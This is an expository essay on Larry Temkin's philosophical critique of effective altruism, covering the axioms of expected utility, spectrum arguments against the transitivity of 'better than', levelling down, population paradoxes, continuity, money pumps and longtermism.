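# Larry Temkin's critique of effective altruism and expected-value reasoning

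## Who Temkin is and what reasoning he disputes

Larry Temkin is an American moral philosopher best known for arguing that outcomes may not line up from worse to better, as most systematic attempts to do good assume they do. Effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, rank causes by how much good they can expect each one to do. Such a ranking requires outcomes to line up in this way, and in practice it usually also requires a number for how good each outcome is. Temkin distrusts those numbers, but he does not object to wanting to do good effectively. In his abstracts for the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2017 Lectures*, he describes doing the most good as one very important reason for helping the needy, alongside reasons of virtue and duty.

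Temkin took his PhD at Princeton in 1983 under Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped later work on future generations. He taught at Rice University and moved to Rutgers in 2000. Rutgers University's *Larry S. Temkin* page now lists him as Distinguished Professor Emeritus. Ben Yeoh, who interviewed him in July 2022 for the podcast site Then Do Better, says that Temkin was Parfit's first doctoral student and supervised the thesis of Nick Beckstead, an early leader of effective altruism. Temkin therefore has close ties to the movement he criticizes, and the economist Tyler Cowen, in a blog post that Yeoh reproduces, calls him "mostly pro-EA". Cowen also stresses that Temkin believes in pluralist, non-additive theories of value and not in expected utility theory.

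Temkin has written three books. *Inequality* (1993) examines what makes one situation worse than another with respect to inequality. *Rethinking the Good* (2012) argues that many firm convictions about what is better or worse conflict with the transitivity of "better than". *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022) is about how the well-off should respond to the world's needy. In it, Temkin explains why he came to doubt that aid to poor countries does as much good as he had assumed.

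### Expected value and the axioms behind it

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation can pay for a clinic that will certainly save 100 lives, or for research that has a 1 percent chance of saving 20,000 and will otherwise save nobody. If each life counts for one unit, the expected value of the clinic is 100 and that of the research is 0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 200. Someone who maximizes expected value would fund the research, even though it has a 99 percent chance of saving no one.

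Why should anyone reason like this? Expected utility theory offers an answer that starts from comparisons and derives the numbers from them. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ~ B for "A and B are equally good", and pA + (1−p)C for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms for a rational agent's preferences. Read as claims about goodness, which is how they matter for Temkin, they come to this:

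- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The same holds for "better than".
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options, at the same odds, does not reverse their order. If A ≽ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p. If a cure is at least as good as a treatment, a 30 percent chance of the cure is at least as good as a 30 percent chance of the treatment, given the same result otherwise.
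- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For some p, pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff is assigned 1 and Amsterdam 0. Bangkok's number depends on which gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam this person finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble has a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists, and the other axioms keep the numbers consistent across comparisons.

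The axioms license treating value as a single number in this sense, which is why Temkin's doubts about them matter so much. Without transitivity, this can fail even when no probabilities are involved. If A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, no scale can represent the ranking, because A's number would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Doubts about continuity raise a different problem, mostly for very small chances of enormous gains or losses. Completeness is also open to doubt. In the encyclopedia's example, it is questionable whether an agent should be able to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty, and people who rank charities face comparisons of that sort all the time.

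The four axioms are also not enough to justify the foundation's arithmetic. They yield a scale for one agent's preferences, and without further assumptions we can't use that scale to compare the size of one person's gain with another's. Counting 20,000 lives as 200 times as valuable as 100 requires additive aggregation, the practice of judging outcomes by summing benefits and burdens across people. Temkin also disputes additive aggregation, on separate grounds.

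### What effective altruists and longtermists are committed to

An effective altruist has to accept less of this than critics often suppose. In *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer (2020) define effective altruism as the project of using evidence and argument to work out which actions would do the most good, and then trying to carry them out without violating moral constraints, such as those against harming or stealing. They tentatively understand "good" as welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. People can join the project while believing that other things matter in themselves, and many effective altruists do not think that only welfare counts.

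MacAskill and Pummer also leave additive aggregation out of the definition. They give an example in which sparing someone a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of welfare and preventing a death is worth 1,000. If these values are simply added up, curing 200,001 headaches (2,000.01 units) does more good than saving two lives (2,000 units). They call this view highly controversial, and they treat aggregation and the calculation of expected goodness as open questions that effective altruists should be working on.

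This is a fair defence of the definition, but the practice is still open to the objection. GiveWell, which assesses charities for the movement, estimated that it cost around $3,500 to prevent one death from malaria with bednets. Such a figure can guide donations only if donors can compare it with what other charities achieve. MacAskill and Pummer reply that exact quantities are unnecessary, and that if effective altruists can only rank activities, they should pursue whichever ranks highest. They also concede that the project would have little scope if most activities could not be compared at all. Neither answer covers the further problem of cycles, in which no activity ranks highest.

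The stakes are higher with longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe the strong version as the view that far-future impact is the most important feature of what we do now. The works they cite for it include one by Beckstead, Temkin's former student. Expected-value reasoning makes the view compelling. MacAskill and Pummer mention an estimate that the Earth could host around 10^16 people over the next billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would then be worth 10,000 lives in expectation, ten times as much as saving a thousand people today for certain. Anyone who doubts that value adds up across people, or that it scales smoothly with probability,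 has a reason not to accept that conclusion.

### Levelling down and the origins of Temkin's pluralism

Temkin is a pluralist about value, holding that several distinct values, such as welfare, fairness and justice, matter in themselves. He likes to compare a good life with all-round gymnastics. A gymnast who is superb on the parallel bars but hopeless at everything else, he told Then Do Better, is not a great all-round gymnast. His case for pluralism about outcomes goes back to *Inequality*, where he argued that it is bad in itself, because it is unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, apart from any misery or unrest that inequality might cause.

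The standard argument against this is the Levelling Down Objection. If half the people in a world were blind, blinding the other half would make everyone equal in sight without helping those who were already blind. Yet if equality is valuable in itself, the all-blind world is better in one respect. Many people find even that claim abominable and conclude that equality is worth having only when it benefits somebody.

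In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, an essay drawn partly from the book, Temkin traces the force of this argument to a principle he calls the Slogan. It holds that no situation can be worse (or better) than another in any respect unless there is somebody for whom it is worse (or better) in some respect. Egalitarians can agree that blinding everyone would be worse all things considered. Their critics need the stronger claim that it would not be better in any respect, and the Slogan gives them that claim because it covers every respect in which outcomes can be compared. If the Slogan were true, desert, rights and fairness could also never make an outcome better except by being good for someone.

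One counterexample is Parfit's non-identity problem. A generation can "live for today", having children at once and using up its resources, or "take care of tomorrow", conserving resources and having children a few years later. The later children would live much better, but they would be different people, since they would come from different sperm and eggs. Living for today does not make the earlier children worse off, because they would never have existed under the other policy, and it makes their parents better off. It is therefore worse for nobody, so the Slogan implies that it cannot be worse, but nearly everyone thinks it is.

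Temkin's second case applies even if the Slogan is meant only for choices that leave the same people in existence, as a defender could argue. He compares two afterlives with the same inhabitants. In the first, saints and sinners each fare as they deserve. In the second, the sinners fare better than the saints, although nobody is worse off than in the first. Temkin thinks the second afterlife is worse in at least one respect, because it is unjust, and he therefore rejects the Slogan.

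The philosopher John Broome accepts the verdict but denies that it counts against the principle, because suffering an injustice is bad for you and so the second afterlife is worse for the saints. Temkin objects that the saints might live in a separate heaven and know nothing of the sinners' luck. That doesn't settle the matter, since people can plausibly be harmed by a wrong or betrayal they never discover. In his stronger objection, the saints gain enough in the second afterlife to outweigh whatever harm the injustice does them, while the sinners still end up ahead. Everyone is then better off on balance, so Broome has to call the second afterlife better, which Temkin refuses to do. From there they mostly report opposite intuitions, and both admit it.

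Roger Crisp, a critic of egalitarianism, gives up the Slogan in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) because of the non-identity problem, but keeps the Levelling Down Objection. He compares a society where everyone has a welfare level of 9 with an alternative where half the same people have 99 and the other half 100, and finds it hard to believe that anything favours the first. He therefore proposes a "Welfarist Restriction" for choices that do not affect who will exist or how many. In these choices, a feature of an outcome that leaves someone undeservedly worse off can count in the outcome's favour only so far as it makes someone else better off, and not undeservedly so. Limiting the restriction to such choices avoids the non-identity problem, and the references to desert allow for the case of the saints and sinners.

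Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, finds it too convenient that Crisp accepts desert, a value that goes beyond anyone's welfare, but no other value of this kind. He could understand believing in none, or in many, but not in exactly one. This objection succeeds against any attempt to derive the restriction from the thought that only welfare matters. It is weaker against someone who judges case by case, and to whom desert seems to matter in the case of the saints but equality does not in the case of the blind.

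To explain why others do feel that pull, Crisp suggests that our sense that inequality is unfair may have grown out of envy, which sympathy then extended to other people's disadvantages. Temkin points out that egalitarians can feel guilty about their own good fortune, or condemn inequalities in long-dead societies, and that envy makes no sense in either case. But Crisp's hypothesis is about the origin of the principle, not the motives of those who now hold it, and he grants such examples. Temkin's better reply is that sympathy leads us to take up another person's complaint only when we already think it reasonable, so a sense of unfairness has to come first.

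Unlike some other critics, Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan, arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can be good for people in a way that equality of outcome cannot. Temkin accepts the implication raised in the Levelling Down Objection. He thinks a world where half the people are blind is worse in one respect than one where everyone is blind, but he does not think anyone should be blinded. "Equality is not all that matters," he writes. "But it matters some."

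Pluralism of this kind is compatible with all four axioms. A pluralist could give welfare, equality and desert fixed weights, add them up for each outcome, and use the totals in an expected-value calculation like the foundation's. Effective altruists would lose only the assumption that welfare is all that makes an outcome good, which many of them never made. Temkin's more damaging claim, developed in *Rethinking the Good*, is that the values relevant to a comparison, or the weight they deserve, can change depending on which two outcomes one is comparing.

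## Why "better than" may not be transitive

In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, Temkin (2014) bases his case against transitivity on two questions he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. The second is which of two very long lives would be better, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, or one with sixteen bites a month and no torture. The torture does no lasting damage, and a pill afterwards erases the memory of it. Temkin estimates that over 95 percent of people choose the shorter, slightly more intense pain in the first case and the life with the extra monthly bite in the second, however long the lives last.

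If "better than" is transitive, these answers can't both be right. Call the life with two years of torture L0. L1 contains slightly milder pain for four years, L2 contains milder pain again for eight, and so on, with fifteen bites a month in every life. Thirty doublings stretch the pain to 2 × 2^30 years, or about 2.1 billion, so all the lives have to be at least that long. Suppose that by L30 the pain has faded to the level of one extra mosquito bite a month. Three claims now conflict:

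- Each life is better than the next: L0 is better than L1, L1 than L2, and so on up to L29 and L30. This is the usual answer to the first question, applied thirty times.
- L30 is better than L0. This is the usual answer to the second question.
- "Better than" is transitive.

L0 is better than L1, and L1 is better than L2, so by transitivity L0 is better than L2. Applying transitivity 29 times along the chain makes L0 better than L30. But most people hold that L30 is better than L0, and two lives cannot each be better than the other. Stuart Rachels devised the first such argument, now called a spectrum argument, in 1993, and Temkin credits him with its basic structure.

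### Two ways of weighing pain

Temkin argues that people weigh the pains differently in the two comparisons. Between neighbours they use additive aggregation, roughly multiplying intensity by duration. If each step cuts the intensity by a fifth and doubles the duration, the product rises by 60 percent, so the longer pain comes out worse. After thirty steps, L30 contains about 1.3 million times as much pain as L0 by this measure, at about one eight-hundredth of the intensity. But hardly anyone multiplies when comparing L30 with L0 directly. People consider what each pain would do to a life, and an occasional itch does very little to one, however long it lasts. Temkin calls this anti-additive aggregation, the judgment that no number of trivial burdens, spread across lives or times, outweighs a grave one.

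Temkin calls the principle behind the neighbouring judgments the First Standard View and the one behind the judgment about the ends the Second Standard View. Both have a limited scope, as he explains in *Reply to Persson* (2014). People apply the first to pains of similar intensity and the second to pains of very different intensity. The two principles therefore never conflict over a single pair, and the problem arises from linking the pairs.

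Anti-additive judgments also cover burdens and benefits to different people. In a case Temkin calls Lollipops for Life, an innocent person must suffer years of agony and a slow, lonely death so that others can each have one lick of a lollipop. Most people think that no number of licks would make this the better outcome. A thousand straws can break one camel's back, but a thousand camels can carry one straw each, even though the number of straws is the same. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of welfare, so they accept that enough licks would outweigh the agony and that enough mosquito bites would be worse than the torture. Temkin calls their position admirably consistent but thinks most people are right to reject it.

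In his review of *Rethinking the Good*, Richard Kraut recounts a version of the chain that doesn't need billion-year lives either. It starts with ten people who are very seriously depressed six days a week. Fifty people with slightly less severe depression would be worse, a much larger group with milder depression would be worse still, and so on until an enormous population feels "pretty down once a month". Few would call that last outcome worse than the first.

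### Whether an outcome has a goodness of its own

On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on features of that outcome. Each outcome therefore has a fixed degree of goodness, which a number (or a range of numbers) can represent, and a ranking by numbers is always transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors relevant to an outcome's goodness, or their weight, can depend on what it is compared with. For example, duration might matter a great deal when comparing two pains of similar intensity but hardly at all when comparing torture with an itch. If the factors or their weights change between comparisons, there is no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive.

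The same contrast bears on Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which concerns populations. The philosopher Michael Huemer describes a version of it on his blog Fake Nous. With sample welfare levels filled in, the three outcomes are:

| Outcome | First billion people | Second billion people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 100 billion |
| A+ | 100 | 80 | 180 billion |
| B | 92 | 92 | 184 billion |

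A+ seems at least as good as A, since it only adds people with good lives. B seems better than A+, because it has more welfare in total and spreads it equally. By transitivity, B is better than A. If we repeat the process, each time doubling the population and lowering everyone's welfare by 8 percent, then after fifty rounds there are about 10^24 people at a welfare level of about 1.5, and transitivity implies that this outcome is better than A. This leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

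Someone who finds B worse than A can stop the slide at the first round, but their judgments then form a cycle. Temkin explains such judgments with what he calls the Narrow Person-Affecting View. It gives weight to how well off we make the people who will exist whatever we choose. People whose existence depends on our choice matter only in that we should avoid harming them, and an outcome harms them only if they would be better off in another available outcome. On this view, A+ is not worse than A, because the first billion fare equally well in both and the added people suffer no harm. B is better than A+, because the same two billion people exist in both, and half of them gain 12 while the others lose 8. But A is better than B, because the first billion lose 8 in B and the happiness of the second billion doesn't count in B's favour. If all three outcomes are available, A+ becomes worse than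 it was next to A alone, because its second billion could have had 92 in B.

Relying on the Narrow Person-Affecting View is risky for Temkin, because he used the non-identity problem to reject the Slogan and concedes that the view is implausible in non-identity cases too. He claims only that it matters in some comparisons. To show that it is hard to discard altogether, he describes an outcome with an endless series of people whose lives are worse than nothing, at welfare levels −1, −2, −3 and so on. In another outcome, the levels are −11, −12, −13 and so on. The first outcome looks better. But suppose that everyone in the second would also exist in the first, further along the series and ten units worse off, and that the first also contains twenty extra people. The second outcome now looks better, although the welfare levels in each outcome are unchanged. The ranking depends on which place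 each person would occupy in the other outcome, and that is not an internal feature of either outcome.

This would be a strong case if it didn't depend on infinity. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, a critical notice of Temkin's book, gives little weight to intuitions about infinite worlds. Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, is less dismissive. He mostly keeps transitivity, but one of Temkin's examples involving infinity troubles him.

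### What Temkin concludes

For many years Temkin argued that "better than" is not transitive, but he now considers that claim too strong. The judgments about neighbouring cases, the judgment about the two ends and the axiom of transitivity cannot all be true, but this does not show which is false. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one drop, can't bear to lose it, and lets go of another to catch it.

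Rejecting any of the three assumptions has a serious drawback. If we reject the First Standard View, then at some point in the chain a slightly milder pain is no worse even if it lasts many times longer. If we reject the Second, enough mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture. Rejecting transitivity would undermine expected utility theory and a common way of choosing. A buyer choosing among seven cars can compare two, discard the worse, and compare the better one with the next. This finds the best car in six comparisons only if no discarded car is better than the last one left. Anyone who ranks charities by comparing two at a time and eliminating the worse one relies on the same assumption.

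Cowen wrote in *Rethinking the Good, by Larry Temkin* (2012), on his blog Marginal Revolution, that he had disagreed with Temkin twenty-two years earlier but now accepted much of the critique. The philosopher Oscar Horta objects that rejecting transitivity would not solve the problem that spectrum arguments pose. He thinks they show that our intuitions are inconsistent, and he counts this against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what we think. Temkin, a moral realist, disputes both points in *Reply to Horta*.

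### Whether the meaning of "better" settles the matter

John Broome holds that comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic. "Taller than" means having more height, so we can know that it is transitive without checking examples. If "better than" likewise means having more goodness, it is a contradiction to say that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and no example could establish such a cycle. Huemer agrees, and adds that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone.

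Temkin accepts that Broome can use the words that way. But in the sense that guides choice, he says, "A is better than B" means that there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A above B in light of everything relevant to that comparison. Whether this relation is transitive depends on how values are structured, which a definition can't settle. Huemer's added claim about goodness is the Internal Aspects View itself, which is what is in dispute. Kraut sides with Temkin here. If pitching decides the games between teams A and B, batting those between B and C, and strategy those between C and A, then A might be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

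It is less clear that changing standards are the right explanation. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that comparative value is necessary for intransitivity but not sufficient. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity* (2023), argues that it isn't necessary either, because transitivity can fail when fixed values have several dimensions that combine non-additively. For example, three options could score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three dimensions, with one option better than another if it scores higher on at least two. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, although no score changes.

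Voorhoeve accepts that value may depend on the alternatives, but he keeps transitivity by including facts about those alternatives in the description of each outcome. Suppose a rescuer can save one person from death, 10,000 from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one, and that very slight impairments count only when no life is at stake. Helping the billions when no life is at stake is better than helping the 10,000, and helping the 10,000 is better than saving the one. Saving the one is better than helping the billions when a life is at stake. There is no cycle, because helping the billions when a life is at stake is a different outcome from helping them when none is. Temkin objects that transitivity was useful because it let us compare fixed alternatives two at a time. Voorhoeve replies that we still can, once we know the full list of options. His approach keeps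 "better than" transitive, but a charity's rank could then depend on what else donors were able to fund.

### Chains that never reach the mosquito bite

In *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003) deny that the judgments about neighbouring pains guarantee a chain from torture to a trivial discomfort. In Zeno's paradox, Achilles seems never to catch the tortoise because each stage of the chase covers less ground than the last. The steps down from torture could shrink in the same way. For example, suppose the badness of a pain is i × t/(t + 1), where i is its intensity and t its length in years, so that badness grows with time but never reaches i. Suppose also that torture has an intensity of 10 and a mosquito bite has an intensity of 1.

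| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.67 |
| 9 | 4 | 7.20 |
| 8 | 10 | 7.27 |
| 7.5 | 50 | 7.35 |
| 7.4 | 200 | 7.36 |

Each pain in the chain is worse than the one before, and some slightly milder pain would always be worse still if it lasted long enough. But the chain can never get below an intensity of 7.36, and no number of mosquito bites is as bad as two years of torture. The ranking is transitive because it assigns one number to each pain.

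Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, calls the flaw merely technical. Temkin and Rachels can stipulate that all the steps are the same size, or point out that people can distinguish only finitely many levels of pain. Either way, the chain reaches the bottom of the scale. The formula then has the ugly consequence that ten years of pain at intensity 8 would be worse than a billion years at 7, the next whole step down, because no pain of intensity 7 has a badness above 7. Carlson finds the equal-step version of the judgment just as plausible as the original, and he seems right about this. Binmore and Voorhoeve have shown that the argument needs a slightly stronger premise, which most people who accept the weaker one would also grant.

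### Whether to trust the intuitions

Voorhoeve's later objection, first developed in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* (2008), is more serious. When two options are nearly alike on one dimension, people tend to focus on the other and give the first too little weight. Neighbouring pains in the sequence have similar intensities, so people judge them mainly by duration. When people compare the first and last pains, the large difference in intensity dominates, and studies of painful episodes have found that people give duration surprisingly little weight unless something draws their attention to it. These habits could produce a cycle of judgments even if the values themselves form no cycle.

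Temkin asks whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597. He surely would not. But with steps that small, the final pain would have to last longer than the age of the universe, and Voorhoeve doubts that we can judge such lives at all. Temkin suggests that seven steps might be enough, just as seven steps of two inches separate a very short man from a very tall one. The sequence would then run from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites. The analogy is weak. If a bite is one eight-hundredth as intense as torture, each of the seven steps must cut the pain by about 60 percent, and doubling the duration does not make up for a cut that large, even on the additive view.

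Temkin's better reply is that chains such as the depression case spread the suffering over many people living ordinary lives. In those cases, the worry is about how we judge large numbers. Huemer suggests that we judge outcomes by how much aversion we feel, and aversion does not grow a thousandfold when the number of victims does. Voorhoeve also questions how widely people share the judgments. The only relevant study he knew of, by Cowell and colleagues in 2010, found that a minority of respondents endorsed both the limited aggregation and the limited non-aggregation that the many-person argument requires. Temkin's 95 percent figure comes from asking audiences one question at a time.

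### Bundles of pains

Huemer also argues from dominance, the principle that making every part of a bundle worse makes the bundle worse. He uses a hundred pains, but four are enough. Suppose that, of pains E1 to E4, E2 is worse than E1, E3 is worse than E2 and E4 is worse than E3, yet E1 is worse than E4. If we take a bundle of E1 and E3 and replace E1 with E2 and E3 with E4, each part gets worse, so the new bundle must be worse. If we then replace E2 with E3 and E4 with E1, each part gets worse again, but the result is the original bundle, which would have to be worse than itself.

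An opponent of transitivity has to reject dominance for bundles, and another of Temkin's cases gives some reason to do so. You can inflict 1,000 days of pain on one person or a single day on each of 1,010 people, and spreading the pain seems better. If you face this choice 1,000 times, with a different single victim each time, always spreading the pain makes all 1,010 people suffer for 1,000 days, while never spreading it makes only 1,000 people suffer that much. The 1,000 choices that each seemed better together produce a worse outcome. But this could equally be a reason to distrust the individual judgments, as an additive aggregationist would say.

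In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) constructs spectrum arguments that combine good and bad experiences. He argues that these commit opponents of transitivity to the view that something good is worse than something that isn't good. This is harder to accept than a cycle among pains.

### Vagueness and incomparability

A spectrum argument looks like a sorites, the paradox in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald. Kraut thinks Temkin successfully rebuts this comparison. The suspect premise in the sorites is that one hair can't make the difference, whereas the judgments about neighbouring cases in a spectrum concern a trade-off, and we would need a separate reason to reject them. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, grants the formal difference but argues that at least some spectrum arguments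 still arise from vagueness.

This has some merit. L0 is better than L1 and worse than L30, so if we compare L0 with each later life in turn, the verdict must change somewhere, between two lives whose pains are almost equally intense. That is odd whether or not "better than" is transitive, though it would be less odd if it were vague where the change falls. In *Spectrum Arguments and Hypersensitivity* (2018), Theron Pummer argues that there is very strong independent reason to reject the combination of judgments. If he is right, its conflict with transitivity is not a strong reason to give up transitivity.

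Perhaps some neighbours in the chain cannot be ranked against each other, an option that Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) examine in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*. There would have to be at least two such gaps. Suppose only L12 and L13 were incomparable. L13 is better than L30, L30 is better than L0, and L0 is better than L12, so by transitivity L13 is better than L12, which means they are comparable. The gaps would also have to remain however long the milder pain lasted, because otherwise Temkin could lengthen it and rebuild the chain. So at those points a slightly milder pain would not be worse even if it lasted a million times as long. Building on Parfit's own response to the Repugnant Conclusion, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) similarly propose that some populations in the sequence are only "almost better" than the ones before them, a relation that is not transitive.

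Incomparability or plain uncertainty may also explain Temkin's most everyday example. He could install a fireplace in his den for $800, install a double-sided one that also warmed his study for $1,100, or do without. The double-sided one seemed worth the extra $300, and the single one seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much for something he would rarely use. He kept moving from one option to the next, and now thinks they really did form a cycle. Kraut suspects that Temkin just didn't know how much he would enjoy each fireplace. Kraut also thinks that even if we found a real cycle, we could rank the options by a second-best standard, as someone buying one of the three baseball teams might rank them by runs scored.

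## From the axioms to the long-term future

Longtermist arguments often involve a choice between a very small chance of an enormous benefit and a smaller, certain one. Continuity is the axiom most directly relevant to such choices. It implies that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Temkin attacked this axiom in his 2001 paper *Worries about Continuity, Expected Utility Theory, and Practical Reasoning*.

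### Continuity and the risk of disaster

Temkin imagines a series of annual incomes that falls from above a million dollars to nothing, one dollar at a time. Continuity seems right for neighbouring incomes, since a large enough chance of gaining a dollar can make up for a small risk of losing one. But someone with a million dollars a year could reasonably think that no chance of one more dollar is worth any risk of losing everything. Accepting continuity for neighbouring incomes nevertheless seems to commit us to accepting it in this case too.

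An example with five outcomes, which is not Temkin's, is enough to show how. Suppose that outcomes A to E run from excellent to disastrous, and that B, C and D are each exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble on their two neighbours. Assume transitivity, and also substitution, the principle that replacing a prize in a gamble with something equally good doesn't change how good the gamble is.

- D is as good as ½C + ½E.
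- C is as good as ½B + ½D. Replacing D turns this into ½B + ¼C + ¼E.
- B is as good as ½A + ½C. Replacing C turns this into ½A + ¼B + ⅛C + ⅛E.

B is therefore exactly as good as a gamble that carries a one-in-eight risk of disaster and can at best yield A. If we also solve for B and C, as in algebra, B comes out as good as a ¾ chance of A and a ¼ chance of E. Solving for them requires both substitution and a strict form of independence, on which mixing the same thing into two options always keeps the better one better. By the same reasoning, $999,999 a year would be exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-a-million risk of no income and otherwise a million dollars a year.

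Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) that Temkin's own proof gives every outcome a number and equates the value of a gamble with its expected value, which already guarantees continuity everywhere. If three outcomes are worth 100, 99 and 0, a gamble with a 99 percent chance of the best and a 1 percent chance of the worst is automatically as good as the middle one. Their replacement proof uses substitution and works for a chain of any length, with any odds at each step.

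Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree with Temkin about which assumption to blame. He treats substitution as almost a principle of logic, which makes transitivity the natural assumption to question. But someone who values safety might find $1,000 for certain exactly as good as a 90 percent chance of $3,000, and still prefer a 45 percent chance of $3,000 to a 50 percent chance of $1,000. That violates substitution, because the second pair is the first pair with a coin flip added before each option. The example depends on a large gap between the prizes, though, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that we can reach the same conclusion without substitution if we extend continuity in the easy cases to gambles as well as outcomes.

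They therefore reject continuity in the easy cases. Somewhere in the chain, a satisfactory income gives way to an unsatisfactory one, and a person just above that line might refuse any risk of falling below it to gain another dollar. Because the line is vague, we can't identify the step where continuity fails, so every step looks fine, as in a sorites paradox. This may well be right about some chains. With incomes, though, it oddly implies that the person at the line would have to turn down a 99.9999 percent chance of gaining a dollar to avoid a tiny chance of losing one.

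Textbooks usually defend continuity by pointing out that people cross busy roads to save a little money. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this shows only that taking such risks can be reasonable, and that refusing them might be reasonable too. They admit that a person who always refuses could give up a great deal over time to avoid a total risk that is still very small, but they think we need not judge a single decision by the policy it belongs to. A foundation can less easily give this reply, because it makes many grants and has to think about policy.

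Doubts about continuity may not count against longtermism at all. If no small gain is worth any risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction, then no small improvement in present lives could justify even a tiny increase in that risk. This constraint is stricter than anything expected-value reasoning implies. Temkin could reply that leaving people in extreme poverty is also a catastrophe, but then he would need some other way to weigh the two.

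### Money pumps

The classic argument for transitivity is that people with cyclic preferences are easy to exploit. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 choosing among a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank brings more prestige for slightly less money, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A, and ends up back at A with $60 less.

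According to Yeoh (2025), in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, Temkin holds that people who give up transitivity need not be vulnerable to money pumps, provided they accept that many comparisons are rough and adopt reasonable decision procedures. One such procedure is to look ahead. A professor who knows the dean's plan can see that accepting B will lead to paying for A again, and so will stop at C. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty calls this the foresight response and modifies the pump to get around it.

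Gustafsson gives a version in which the professor loses money because they look ahead. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for a $20 fee, and accepting ends the offers. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if the professor refuses that too, the dean offers C for free. Someone who turns down all three offers keeps A and pays nothing. But the professor knows that at the last offer they would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. The professor prefers A to B by more than $20, so they pay.

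The professor might try resolving to refuse every offer, but Gustafsson thinks this policy has problems once someone spells it out. Another possible escape comes from Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, on which the value of an outcome may depend on the alternatives. Paying $20 for A when A was available for free might be worse than B, even if paying $20 for A would otherwise be better than B. Gustafsson replies that we should distinguish outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference, and that here it isn't. This seems right for job contracts but is less convincing for Voorhoeve's rescuer, because whether a life was at stake matters morally.

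What it is rational to prefer can also differ from what is better. If three outcomes really did form a cycle, a person who lost money by following it would have judged each pair correctly. Huemer takes the loss as evidence that one of the judgments was wrong, which is plausible, but a money pump can't prove it.

Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments that he considers compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he has only an argument that is almost a money pump. This method therefore gives the least support to continuity, the axiom most relevant to tiny chances of enormous gains.

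### Temkin's objections to longtermism

Temkin does not deny that we have duties to future people. In his July 2022 conversation with Yeoh, he credited Parfit with exposing a "huge hole" in moral thinking, which had concentrated on people alive today. In his 2014 essay, Temkin goes further and writes that he would want our civilization to make significant sacrifices to keep the universe habitable 4,000 years from now, even if he knew we would die out in 1,000 years regardless. He cares much less about whether distant regions of space contain anyone.

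Temkin rejects using expected utility theory to decide how much weight the future gets. He told Yeoh that he had challenged at least three of the theory's axioms, and that a theory with false axioms is false. He called Beckstead's thesis brilliant but objected that it treats expected utility theory as the fundamental principle of rational choice.

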